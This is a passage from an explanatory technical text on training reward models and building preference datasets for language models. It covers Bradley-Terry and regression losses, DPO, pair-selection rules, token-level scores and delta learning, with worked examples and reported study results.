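With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. For longer rankings, it accounts for the overlap between pairs, so it needs no separate averaging over them. It is less convenient when a rater ties two answers in the middle of a ranking, because this simple version has no term for a tie, while a pairwise loss can leave that pair out. Lambert gives the early open models Starling 7B and 34B as examples of the Plackett-Luce approach. He adds that developers use the finished model the same way whichever loss they trained it with, and that none of the many changes to the Bradley-Terry loss has become a settled best practice.

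### Adding the strength of a preference

Neither loss distinguishes a narrow preference, such as A over B, from a strong one, such as A over D.

Meta tried to use the strength of each preference in its Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )

The margin m is larger when raters expressed a stronger preference. If they had given A a 5 and D a 2, m could be 3. The starting scores already put A above D by 0.5, for a loss of 0.47. With a margin of 3, the loss becomes 2.58 and the size of the gradient on each score rises from 0.38 to 0.92, so training still moves the scores strongly apart even though they are already in the right order. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements at larger scale.

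Another option is regression, which trains the model directly on ratings. The model predicts the rating each answer received, and the loss is the squared error. Researchers had found it hard to tell whether this works better than Bradley-Terry, because public datasets contained either ratings or preferences, and the datasets differed in prompts and quality. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

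Three to five annotators first rated two answers to each prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Under the guidelines, annotators should rate A slightly better than B, since both are correct and B is needlessly long, and much better than D, which is wrong. The comparison between C and D is less certain. An annotator might well reject both, since neither gives a correct temperature, and the dataset would then contain no preference label for the vague answer and the false one.

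Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair. They removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, as well as those whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, of which they used 6,766 for training. Agreement on the strength and direction of preference rose from 0.49 in the raw data to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that rise comes directly from removing the disputed cases, so the experiment compares the training methods on unusually clean labels.

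The preferences recorded differences that the ratings did not. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, preferences derived from ratings also made comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models.

HelpSteer2-Preference compares plain, margin and scaled losses. It trains every version from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tests each on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), so a strong preference counts like several copies of a weak one. Unlike the margin loss, it does not require any particular gap between the two answers' scores.

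| Training method | RewardBench score, from the base model | Score when training continued from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | not applicable |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best regression model scored 93.0, and the best scaled Bradley-Terry model scored 92.7. With fewer than 3,000 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of about half a point, so the 0.3-point difference is too small to favour either approach. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between them matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

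The combined model did better, at 93.7, and extending the change in its weights beyond where training had stopped raised this to 94.1. But it had learned from both sets of labels, so the additional information may explain part of its advantage.

One practical advantage of regression is that its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, a predicted 4 means a perfectly helpful answer for any prompt. The 94.1 model, whose last stage of training was Bradley-Terry, gave the test answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which mean little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

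### What a comparison leaves out

Margins and ratings can show how much better one answer was, but not why. The comparison between A and C records only the two answers and the fact that A won. A is correct, but it is also shorter, sounds more certain, contains a figure and mentions air pressure. A reward model can lower its loss by giving credit for any of these features.

The rater's other choices rule out some explanations. B beat C despite its length, so brevity alone can't explain the ranking. C beat D, so neither a figure nor a confident tone alone can explain it. But a model that gave points for the words "air pressure" would put A and B above C and D, and so get four of the six pairs right without having learned the correct temperature. It would also give a high score to "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is lower", which is wrong by 20 degrees.

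More prompts and more varied answers make such shortcuts less successful. If the candidates had included that 70 °C answer and the rater had put it last, the loss would have penalized the shortcut. But no dataset covers every case. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and prefers a cautious one to a shorter one that leaves out an important warning. The label does not determine how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would have chosen. The reward model has to infer this from many comparisons, and several inferences may fit equally well outside the range of its training data.

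A low loss therefore shows that the scores match the raters' choices, but not whether the scores depend on the qualities that led raters to choose those answers. Accuracy on new pairs has the same limitation when those pairs allow the same shortcuts.

### Models that compare answers or write critiques

Alternatively, a pairwise preference model reads the prompt and two candidate answers together and judges which answer is better. Given A and D, it can in principle pick out the one point that matters, 90 or 100 degrees, while an ordinary reward model has to score each answer without seeing the other. The pairwise model also doesn't have to place all answers on a single scale, so it can represent preferences that form a cycle.

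The drawback of a pairwise model is that it can't score a single answer. Four candidates require six comparisons, or twelve if the developer checks each pair in both orders, and in reinforcement learning the policy's answer needs another answer to be compared with. Wang and colleagues trained a pairwise model to output only which answer was better. It scored 90.0 on RewardBench, while their plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5. They suspect the pairwise task is harder to learn because the model in effect has to score both answers and then compare the scores.

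A critique-writing reward model writes an explanation before giving a verdict or score, so developers can train it on the reasons that an ordinary comparison omits. When comparing A and C, for example, an annotator might write that A gives the temperature and C does not.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea using the written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained a model to write a justification in the annotators' style and then state which answer was better. The model scored 88.1 when trained on up to three justifications per pair and 86.1 when trained on one. A version trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0. They suggest that a model may find its own basis for a verdict more effectively than it can learn one from people's free-form comments.

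This was a single experiment with about 6,600 pairs from general conversation, and annotators got little guidance on how to write their explanations. Wang and colleagues caution that more data or more structured justifications could change the outcome. The experiment also tested only models that imitate people's explanations, so it is weaker evidence about models that learn to write critiques another way. Lambert likewise writes that generative reward models, the broader class that gives judgments in words, tend to trail ordinary reward models on tests designed for reward models.

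Critiques also take more computation than single-number scores. Producing a score takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a critique can take hundreds of tokens. The difference matters a lot in reinforcement learning, which may require millions of scores, but much less when a person will read the critique before making the final decision. A written reason is useful to that person even if the model's verdicts are somewhat less accurate, provided they check the reason too.

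### Scores at every token

The ordinary loss also doesn't capture where an answer went wrong, because it trains only the score at the last token. The output layer could score every earlier token too, but nothing in training makes those scores meaningful. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether the scores halfway through two answers could predict which would be preferred. For most of the ordinary reward models, accuracy was close to chance (50%).

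Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, trains the earlier scores by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. With rₖ as the score after token k and r_K as the score at the end, the loss for a pair becomes

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.1 · Σ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)² + 0.01 · Σ (rₖ − r_K)²

where each sum covers all the tokens before the last, in both answers. The first added term draws each score towards the next one, and the second draws it towards the final score. In both, the program treats the later score as fixed, so that early scores adapt to late ones. When Nikulkov let the final score move too, the model's accuracy on complete answers deteriorated sooner.

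Predicting the average minimizes the squared error, so the ideal score at any point in an answer is the average final score of answers that begin with the same words. Suppose 70% of answers to the boiling-point prompt that begin "It depends" end with a score of −1, and the other 30% go on to give the temperature and end with a score of 2. The ideal score after those two words is then −0.1.

Nikulkov trained models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on a public preference dataset, holding out a tenth of it for testing. For the largest model, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers hardly changed, from 93.5% to 93.6%. The abstract gives the starting point for the halfway figure as 50%, but the ordinary version of that model scored 60.1%. Some small models gained much less. At 1.7 billion parameters, for example, halfway accuracy rose only from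 52.3% to 57.6%.

In one illustration, he used an answer that listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but had 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct. In our example, we would hope to see a similar drop at "100" in answer D.

Such a drop still needs careful interpretation, because the score after a few words is a forecast of how the answer will end, not a measure of the words so far. A low score after "It depends" may only mean that answers that open that way usually turn out badly. The forecast also depends on the rest of the answer resembling the training data, and Nikulkov found that even then the scores only approximate the true average.

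The scores were also a limited substitute for detailed human labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, a version trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for the best comparable method. A much larger model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3.

The most direct benefit may be that reinforcement learning needs less memory and time. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, normally trains a separate value model to predict the final reward while an answer is still incomplete. Nikulkov's reward model already makes that prediction, so it can serve as both models. Using it this way, unchanged, reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores. He also tested a policy whose value model was a lightly adapted copy of the new reward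 model against a policy trained in the ordinary way. A model judge preferred the new policy's answers 33.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 34.3%, and the remaining comparisons were tied or depended on the order of the answers.

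## How a reward model labels a preference dataset

After a reward model scores the answers to each prompt in a preference dataset, the developer has to choose which two to pair. Developers usually pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Finding the Sweet Spot*). They have also tried several other methods, and the choice affects what a model can learn from the dataset.

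### The labelling procedure

For each prompt, the developer's program does the following:

1. Sample N answers from the policy, at a temperature of about 0.8. Five answers are a common choice.
2. Remove duplicates and answers that broke off at the length limit.
3. Run the prompt and each answer through the reward model and record the score.
4. Apply a selection rule that picks two answers. Mark the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected".
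5. Discard the pair if it fails a filter, such as a minimum score gap.
6. Store the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

If the dataset also stores the two scores and the names of the models that wrote and scored the answers, later users can apply a stricter filter or remove the labels of a reward model that turned out to be faulty.

Generating the answers takes most of the compute. For 60,000 prompts, five answers per prompt makes 300,000 answers, and 200 per prompt makes 12 million.

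A minimum score gap is a safer filter than a minimum score, because scores are not comparable across prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a minimum gap of 1 keeps only the pairs in which the higher-scoring answer has at least a 73% predicted chance of being preferred.

### Training a policy on the pairs with DPO

Developers can train another reward model on the finished dataset, with the same Bradley-Terry loss they would use for human labels, or train a policy on it directly with DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

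DPO starts from the objective that developers use in reinforcement learning, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to prompt x add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.7 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer against the other by e⁷, or about 1,100, so a small scoring error can greatly change the policy.

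Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

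loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

The first term inside the sigmoid measures how far training has raised the chosen answer's probability above its starting level. The second does the same for the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues call each term an implicit reward because it replaces the reward model's score.

Suppose the chosen answer gives 90 °C, the rejected answer 100 °C, and β is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. As in reward-model training, the gradient gives more weight to pairs still ranked in the wrong order, but here the ranking comes from the implicit rewards. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model's output degenerated.

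DPO has the same mathematical target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs cover the possible answers well. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the policy generates no answers during training. The program only computes how probable the stored answers are under the policy, so DPO amounts to supervised learning on a fixed list of pairs. It takes less compute and is simpler to run, but the reward model never scores new behavior the policy develops.

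DPO also ignores the score gap. A pair with a gap of 4 and a pair with a gap of 0.5 start with the same loss, because the dataset records only which answer won. Lambert describes several variants that address this. For example, REBEL adds the reward model's margin back into the loss, and conservative DPO assumes that a certain share of the labels are wrong.

Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. Suppose both begin with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the correct one to 0.08 and the wrong one to 0.01. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59, although the policy now gives the correct answer less often. The lost probability of 0.11 has gone to other answers, which may not appear in any pair. Lambert writes that both probabilities often fall in practice and the exact effect is not well understood.

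### Eight answers and the rules for pairing them

Suppose the policy writes eight new answers to the boiling-point prompt, and the reward model scores them at 3.1, 2.4, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2, 0.6 and −0.9. The answer scored 3.1 is correct but padded, the one scored 2.4 is correct and concise, the one scored 1.9 is vague, and the one scored −0.9 is wrong. The reward model's one mistake among these four is ranking the padded answer above the concise one.

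| Selection rule | Chosen | Rejected | Does it pair the concise answer with the vague one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Padded (3.1) | Wrong (−0.9) | No |
| Best against random | Padded (3.1) | Any of the other seven, with equal probability | No |
| All pairs with a gap of at least 1 | 16 different pairs | 16 different pairs | No, the gap is only 0.5 |
| All pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 | 24 different pairs | 24 different pairs | Yes |
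| Nearest to two standard deviations above and below the mean | Padded (3.1) | Wrong (−0.9) | No |

Pairing the highest-ranked answer with the lowest produces a correct label here, since a padded correct answer is better than a wrong one. But a policy trained on the pair could learn to pad as easily as it could learn the right temperature. The pair does not include the concise answer, so it does not train the policy to favour brevity, or to prefer a definite figure to a vague reply.

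Best against random adds variety, but one time in seven it selects the concise answer as the rejected one and stores a wrong label. Equally often, it pairs the padded answer with the vague one, which at least contrasts an answer that gives the temperature with one that doesn't.

A minimum gap of 1 excludes the wrong label, because the padded and concise answers' scores are only 0.7 apart. It also excludes the useful contrast between the concise answer and the vague one. A minimum gap of 0.5 admits both pairs. No minimum gap can keep the useful pair and drop the mislabeled one, because the mislabeled pair has the larger gap.

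The scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.16, so two standard deviations below the mean is −0.8. The answer with the nearest score is the wrong one, at −0.9, so the rule selects the same pair as pairing the best answer with the worst. The two rules will often select the same pair when there are only eight answers, but they differ when developers sample many more.

### How far apart the two answers should be

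Xiao and colleagues tested whether more samples would improve the pairs. They sampled up to 200 answers to each prompt from four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored them with a public reward model, and trained each model on its own best and worst answers with DPO. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. One version of the test adjusts the win rate for length, so that a model gains less by writing longer answers.

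More samples did not help. One model's results fluctuated, and another's improved slightly before declining. Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, fell as the number of samples rose.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues picked seven answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 kinds of pair, and the team trained a separate policy on each kind for each of the four models, 84 policies in all.

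In most cases, the best results came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. This gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18%, about 3 percentage points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairs with a small gap did badly. The win rate was only 34.63% when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above it. Still, none of the 84 policies did worse than the model it started from.

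Pairing the best answer with the worst produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may also be one that the policy would hardly ever repeat, so discouraging it would achieve little.

For developers who cannot generate 200 samples, they suggest rejecting the lowest-scoring of five randomly drawn answers, while taking the chosen answer from all the samples. With this rule, results generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200. But if scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five answers is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the lowest of 200. The shortcut therefore doesn't reproduce the rule it replaces, though under both rules the rejected answer is poor without being extreme.

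The gain from sampling more answers was modest. With 400 answers per prompt, the new rule reached a length-adjusted win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best-against-worst rule. But an earlier project reported 48.2% for the same model using best-against-worst with only five answers, so a developer with a limited budget loses little by staying with five.

When five of the eight boiling-point answers are drawn at random, the lowest-scoring one is the wrong answer in 35 of the 56 possible draws and the answer with a score of 0.6 in another 15. It is never the vague answer, because four of the eight would have to score higher and only three do. The chosen answer is always the padded one. Xiao and colleagues note that their method assumes a strong reward model, and choosing a different rejected answer does not correct a mistake at the top of the ranking.

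### Training another reward model on the pairs

Some developers train a new reward model on pairs that an older one labelled, for example to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out which scores the new model should learn for a given selection rule and number of answers per prompt (N).

Let F(y) be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that the labelling model scores no higher than y. The median answer has an F of 0.5, and one better than 90% of the rest has an F of about 0.9. If every individual answer is rare, as long texts usually are, the formulas in the paper simplify to these scores, apart from a constant for each prompt:

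- best against random: (N − 1) · log F(y)
- best against worst: (N − 1) · log( F(y) / (1 − F(y)) )

The formulas apply to an idealized case in which the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. In the usual procedure, both answers come from the same N candidates, and the higher-scoring one always wins. The loss therefore keeps falling as the new model widens the gaps between its scores, and no finite set of scores is best. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the scores are limited in size, the usual procedure approaches the idealized one as N grows.

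The formulas use only each answer's rank, so the new model would learn the same thing if the labelling model had scored the padded answer at 30 instead of 3.1. The new model learns the labelling model's ordering, including its mistakes, but not the distances between its scores.

The two rules also space the answers differently. With N at 8, best against random puts the median answer 11.3 points above one at the 10th percentile, but puts an answer at the 90th percentile only 4.1 points above the median. The new model therefore learns to separate poor answers from average ones more sharply than average ones from good ones. Under best against worst, both gaps are 15.4 points. With N at 2, all these gaps are a seventh as large.

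Larger gaps make the order easier to learn from few pairs, because a small error in a score is less likely to reverse it. But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. Suppose a developer draws N of the eight boiling-point answers at random and pairs the best with the worst. With two answers, all 28 pairs are equally likely, including the concise answer with the vague one. Only one answer scores between those two, so the chance of pairing them falls to 1 in 56 with three answers and to zero with four or more. The chance of pairing the padded answer with the wrong one rises from 1 in 28 with two answers to about 1 in 5 with four, and to certainty with eight.

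Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on synthetic data. With few pairs, a large N gave better accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, an N of 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than an N of 8.

They then used real prompts, answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a public reward model as the labeller. A large N again helped when pairs were few. A new model trained on 2,048 pairs with N at 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N at 2, although the second dataset needed half as many answers in total. This time, the small N caught up as the number of pairs grew but never moved ahead. Pairing the best answer with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one on small datasets, and about equally well on large ones.

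The study recommends sampling many answers per prompt (a large N) when labels are expensive, as with human raters, and few when labels are cheap, as with a reward model. A developer who labels with a reward model should therefore normally sample few answers per prompt and spend the savings on more prompts. This advice is for training reward models, and the study did not test policies trained on the pairs.

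A developer can also change which answers the policy supplies. According to the analysis, two answers become easier to tell apart when more of the policy's answers score between them. In an experiment on safety data, accuracy improved when Pukdee and colleagues sampled more low-scoring answers, which put more answers between the harmful and acceptable ones. For the boiling-point prompt, the developer would want more answers like "Below 100 °C, probably around 90", which score between the vague answer and the concise one.

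### Selecting pairs by difficulty or by model

The rules so far build pairs from new answers. Two studies from 2025 instead start with a finished dataset and examine which of its pairs are worth keeping.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs that are hardest for a policy already trained on preferences. They use that policy and its earlier version to compute the implicit reward of each answer, then select the pairs where the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's is smallest. They argue that these pairs produce the largest gradients in DPO.

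They trained a different policy on the selected tenth of each of four datasets. Its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were between 17.9% and 20.6%, compared with 17.8% to 18.7% for the full datasets. Training on a random tenth gave win rates only 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than training on the selected tenth. With 805 test questions, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the main evidence for the selection rule is that it beat random choice on all four datasets. The results are stronger evidence that much of the data was redundant.

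The selected pairs worked less well for training reward models. In three of four cases, models trained on them had lower total accuracy on RewardBench than models trained on the full dataset, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. On one dataset, accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

The rule can also favor mislabeled pairs, a problem the gradient argument doesn't resolve. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed difference, so they first select pairs on which the experienced policy would reverse the label. Some of these labels will correct the policy's mistakes, but others will be wrong. If a dataset marked the padded boiling-point answer as chosen and the concise one as rejected, a policy that rightly preferred the concise answer would place this pair near the top of the list.

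Small gaps helped in Qi and colleagues' study and hurt in Xiao and colleagues', but the two studies measured different gaps. Xiao and colleagues used the reward model's scores, which estimate how much better one answer is than the other. Qi and colleagues used implicit rewards, which measure what a policy has learned from its training. A correct answer and a plausible false one can be far apart in reward model score but close in implicit reward, and such a pair would fit both studies' rules for choosing pairs.

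In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference pair's value depends on the model, because the same pair can help one model and harm another. They estimate a pair's influence by how closely the weight changes it would cause match those that would reduce the loss on a separate validation set.

In tests on two small models, 5,000 pairs were divided into three equal groups by influence, and DPO training was continued on each group. The low-influence pairs raised the loss on held-out pairs. The high-influence pairs lowered it at first and then raised it, apparently because the models overfitted to a narrow set of cases. Only the middle group lowered the loss steadily.

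Computing the influence of those 5,000 pairs took almost 10 hours for a model of about a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two substitute measures that together take about five minutes to compute. One is the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for the two answers. The other is the difference between a pair's loss under the policy and its loss under a copy of the policy trained on the validation set. They keep the pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures.

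Training on the selected 52% to 64% of the data gave win rates against the starting model that averaged 13.58% higher, in relative terms, than training on all of it. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO, the improvement averaged 8.8 percentage points over four tests. Much of the improvement came from filtering the data at all, rather than from the particular method. On one of those tests, the win rate was 77.6% with the full data, 82.7% with data selected by an external reward model, and 84.0% with data selected by the new method.

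The selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between families, which fits the claim that a pair's value depends on the model. On one test, using GPT-4's scores as a general-purpose filter lowered the win rate of Qwen3-8B from 62.1% to 52.2%. A published dataset that has been filtered is therefore partly fitted to a particular model, and it is safer for the developer to publish the unfiltered pairs as well.

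### On-policy and borrowed answers

The procedure samples answers from the policy the developer is about to train. Many developers instead use answers from other models, or reuse a published dataset in which none of the answers come from that policy.

This might matter because the DPO loss changes the probabilities of the stored answers. If the policy would almost never have written either of them, the change has little direct effect on what it does write, so any benefit has to come from the policy generalizing to its own answers.

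Rafailov and colleagues recommend that π₀ be the model that wrote the answers. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune the policy on the chosen answers, which are half the data, so that the starting policy resembles the source of those answers.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether answers come from the policy itself. Lambert reports that work around the release of Tülu 3 in 2024 found that some answers needed to come from the policy, within a larger pool from other models. In 2025, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 independently used answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the chosen ones and answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones. The theory behind this, called delta learning, is that the difference between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them. This approach can work without a reward model, because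 the developer assumes that the larger model's answer is better.

The two findings may be compatible. A policy can learn general habits, such as giving the right figure, from a consistent difference in quality, even in text it would not have written. But faults peculiar to one policy are unlikely to appear in answers from other sources.

On-policy pairs also become less relevant during training. Suppose one in eight of the policy's answers gave the wrong boiling point when the developer built the dataset. After training on pairs that reject this answer, the policy may give it once in a thousand attempts. These pairs now have a wide gap in implicit reward, so they have little weight in the gradient. Most of the policy's current answers, which may be padded in new ways, appear in no pair. If a pair's value depends on the model, as Zhang and colleagues found, it can change as the model changes.

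The remedy for old pairs is to collect new ones during training. Online DPO generates new answers from the current policy, and a related method, discriminator-guided DPO, uses a reward model to label new pairs. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning performed slightly better than ordinary DPO in several comparisons, and that one proposed reason is DPO's reliance on answers from earlier or different models. This is indirect evidence that old pairs limit a policy's performance, because those comparisons changed the training method as well as the data.

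New answers do not help if the reward model that labels them has the same faults as before. Once the wrong answers have disappeared, the next eight samples may differ mainly in length. A reward model that overrates padding would mark the longest as chosen and the shortest as rejected, so training on the refreshed dataset would encourage padding more directly than training on the old one. Developers who repeat the procedure therefore also need new human comparisons.

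## What published datasets labelled by models show

Several developers have released the datasets they labelled with models and reported the results of training on them. These results indicate how well a project can do with few or no human comparisons.

An early example is UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023. They collected about 64,000 prompts, took four answers to each from a varied pool of models, and had GPT-4 rate every answer. A year later, the paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO, kept the prompts but replaced the answers to each with five new ones from the model about to be trained. A reward model then picked the best and the worst. UltraFeedback is still in use. For example, Zhang and colleagues took from it the 5,000 pairs that they sorted by influence.

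### Tülu 3 with and without its strong models

In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI described how it built the preference data for Tülu 3. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it started with 271,000 prompts, collected answers from strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, it stored the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average score over 11 tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, from 57.2 to 63.0. The GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025).

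Geng and colleagues then kept the prompts and the starting model, but had the small model Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o gave the new chosen answers an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data. The model trained on the new answers nevertheless scored 63.4, slightly higher than the one trained on the original data.

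One of the 11 tests, AlpacaEval 2, uses a model to judge answers, while the others check them against a key or with a program. Without AlpacaEval 2, either dataset raises the average from 61.7 to 66.1. The cheaper dataset therefore still matches the more expensive one, but about a third of each dataset's gain across all 11 tests comes from AlpacaEval 2.

To check the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same pairs. Its choices matched the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. They also repeated the recipe on OLMo 2 7B, which raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on that model's own judged dataset gave 54.8.

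The size rule is less reliable on some other tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size-based labels with known correct answers. This was possible for only 18% to 24% of pairs, mostly because both answers in the rest were wrong. When exactly one answer was right, it came from the larger model 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agentic tasks, in which a model works through several actions, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. For the boiling-point prompt, the rule would store a wrong label if the small model wrote 90 °C and the large one wrote 100 °C.

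### Why a gap between weak answers can be enough

Delta learning, the theory behind such pairs, implies that they can improve a model even if both answers are worse than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues first tested this by removing every answer in UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 64.5.

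Another experiment varied the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1. The preference pairs pushed the number of headings up or down without setting a target. This kind of training is useful when the preferred answers are more accurate, but harmful when they only have more padding.

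Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. They represent each language model as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Let α₀ be this cosine for the model being trained, α_c for the source of the chosen answers and α_r for the source of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen answers pulls the trained model towards their source, which makes it worse if α_c is below α₀. Preference training instead moves it along the difference between the two sources. The component of that difference along the ideal direction is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen answers come from the better source.

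The movement also has a part that points elsewhere. Training improves the model if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0

where s measures how far that other part points in the same direction as the trained model's existing errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.6 for the trained model, 0.3 for the better source and 0.1 for the worse one. The first term is 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.128, so training helps as long as s stays below about 0.21. Errors in unrelated directions rarely line up when there are many dimensions, so s is usually close to zero. It need not be close to zero for real models that share a habit. If the trained model already pads its answers, and the better source pads more than the worse one, s is positive and training will add to the padding.

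Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it had been before training. Both models in each of these pairs were much stronger than the model being trained, so lowering the probability of the rejected answers may have discouraged good behaviour.

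*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in mathematical reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on answers from two small models, with the larger one's answers marked as chosen. This worked about as well as training on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which a checker had sorted into correct and incorrect. Using a stronger source for the chosen answers barely changed mathematics scores but improved scores in science and coding.

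In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took all the answers from one model and varied only which of them were correct. Training raised the mathematics score of the model being trained from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Pairs that ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one gave the best result, but even the reverse ranking gave a small gain. A higher benchmark score after training is therefore weak evidence that a dataset's labels are right. Lee and colleagues suggest that much of the useful difference between answers is in their reasoning. Training on only the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in reasoning quality, as rated by a model judge, matched or beat training on the full set of about 16,500.

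### What else two fixed models pass on

For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute built 125,000 delta pairs from answers by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Another 125,000 pairs use answers from 23 open models, judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 more are multi-turn conversations. For the version that reasons at length, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

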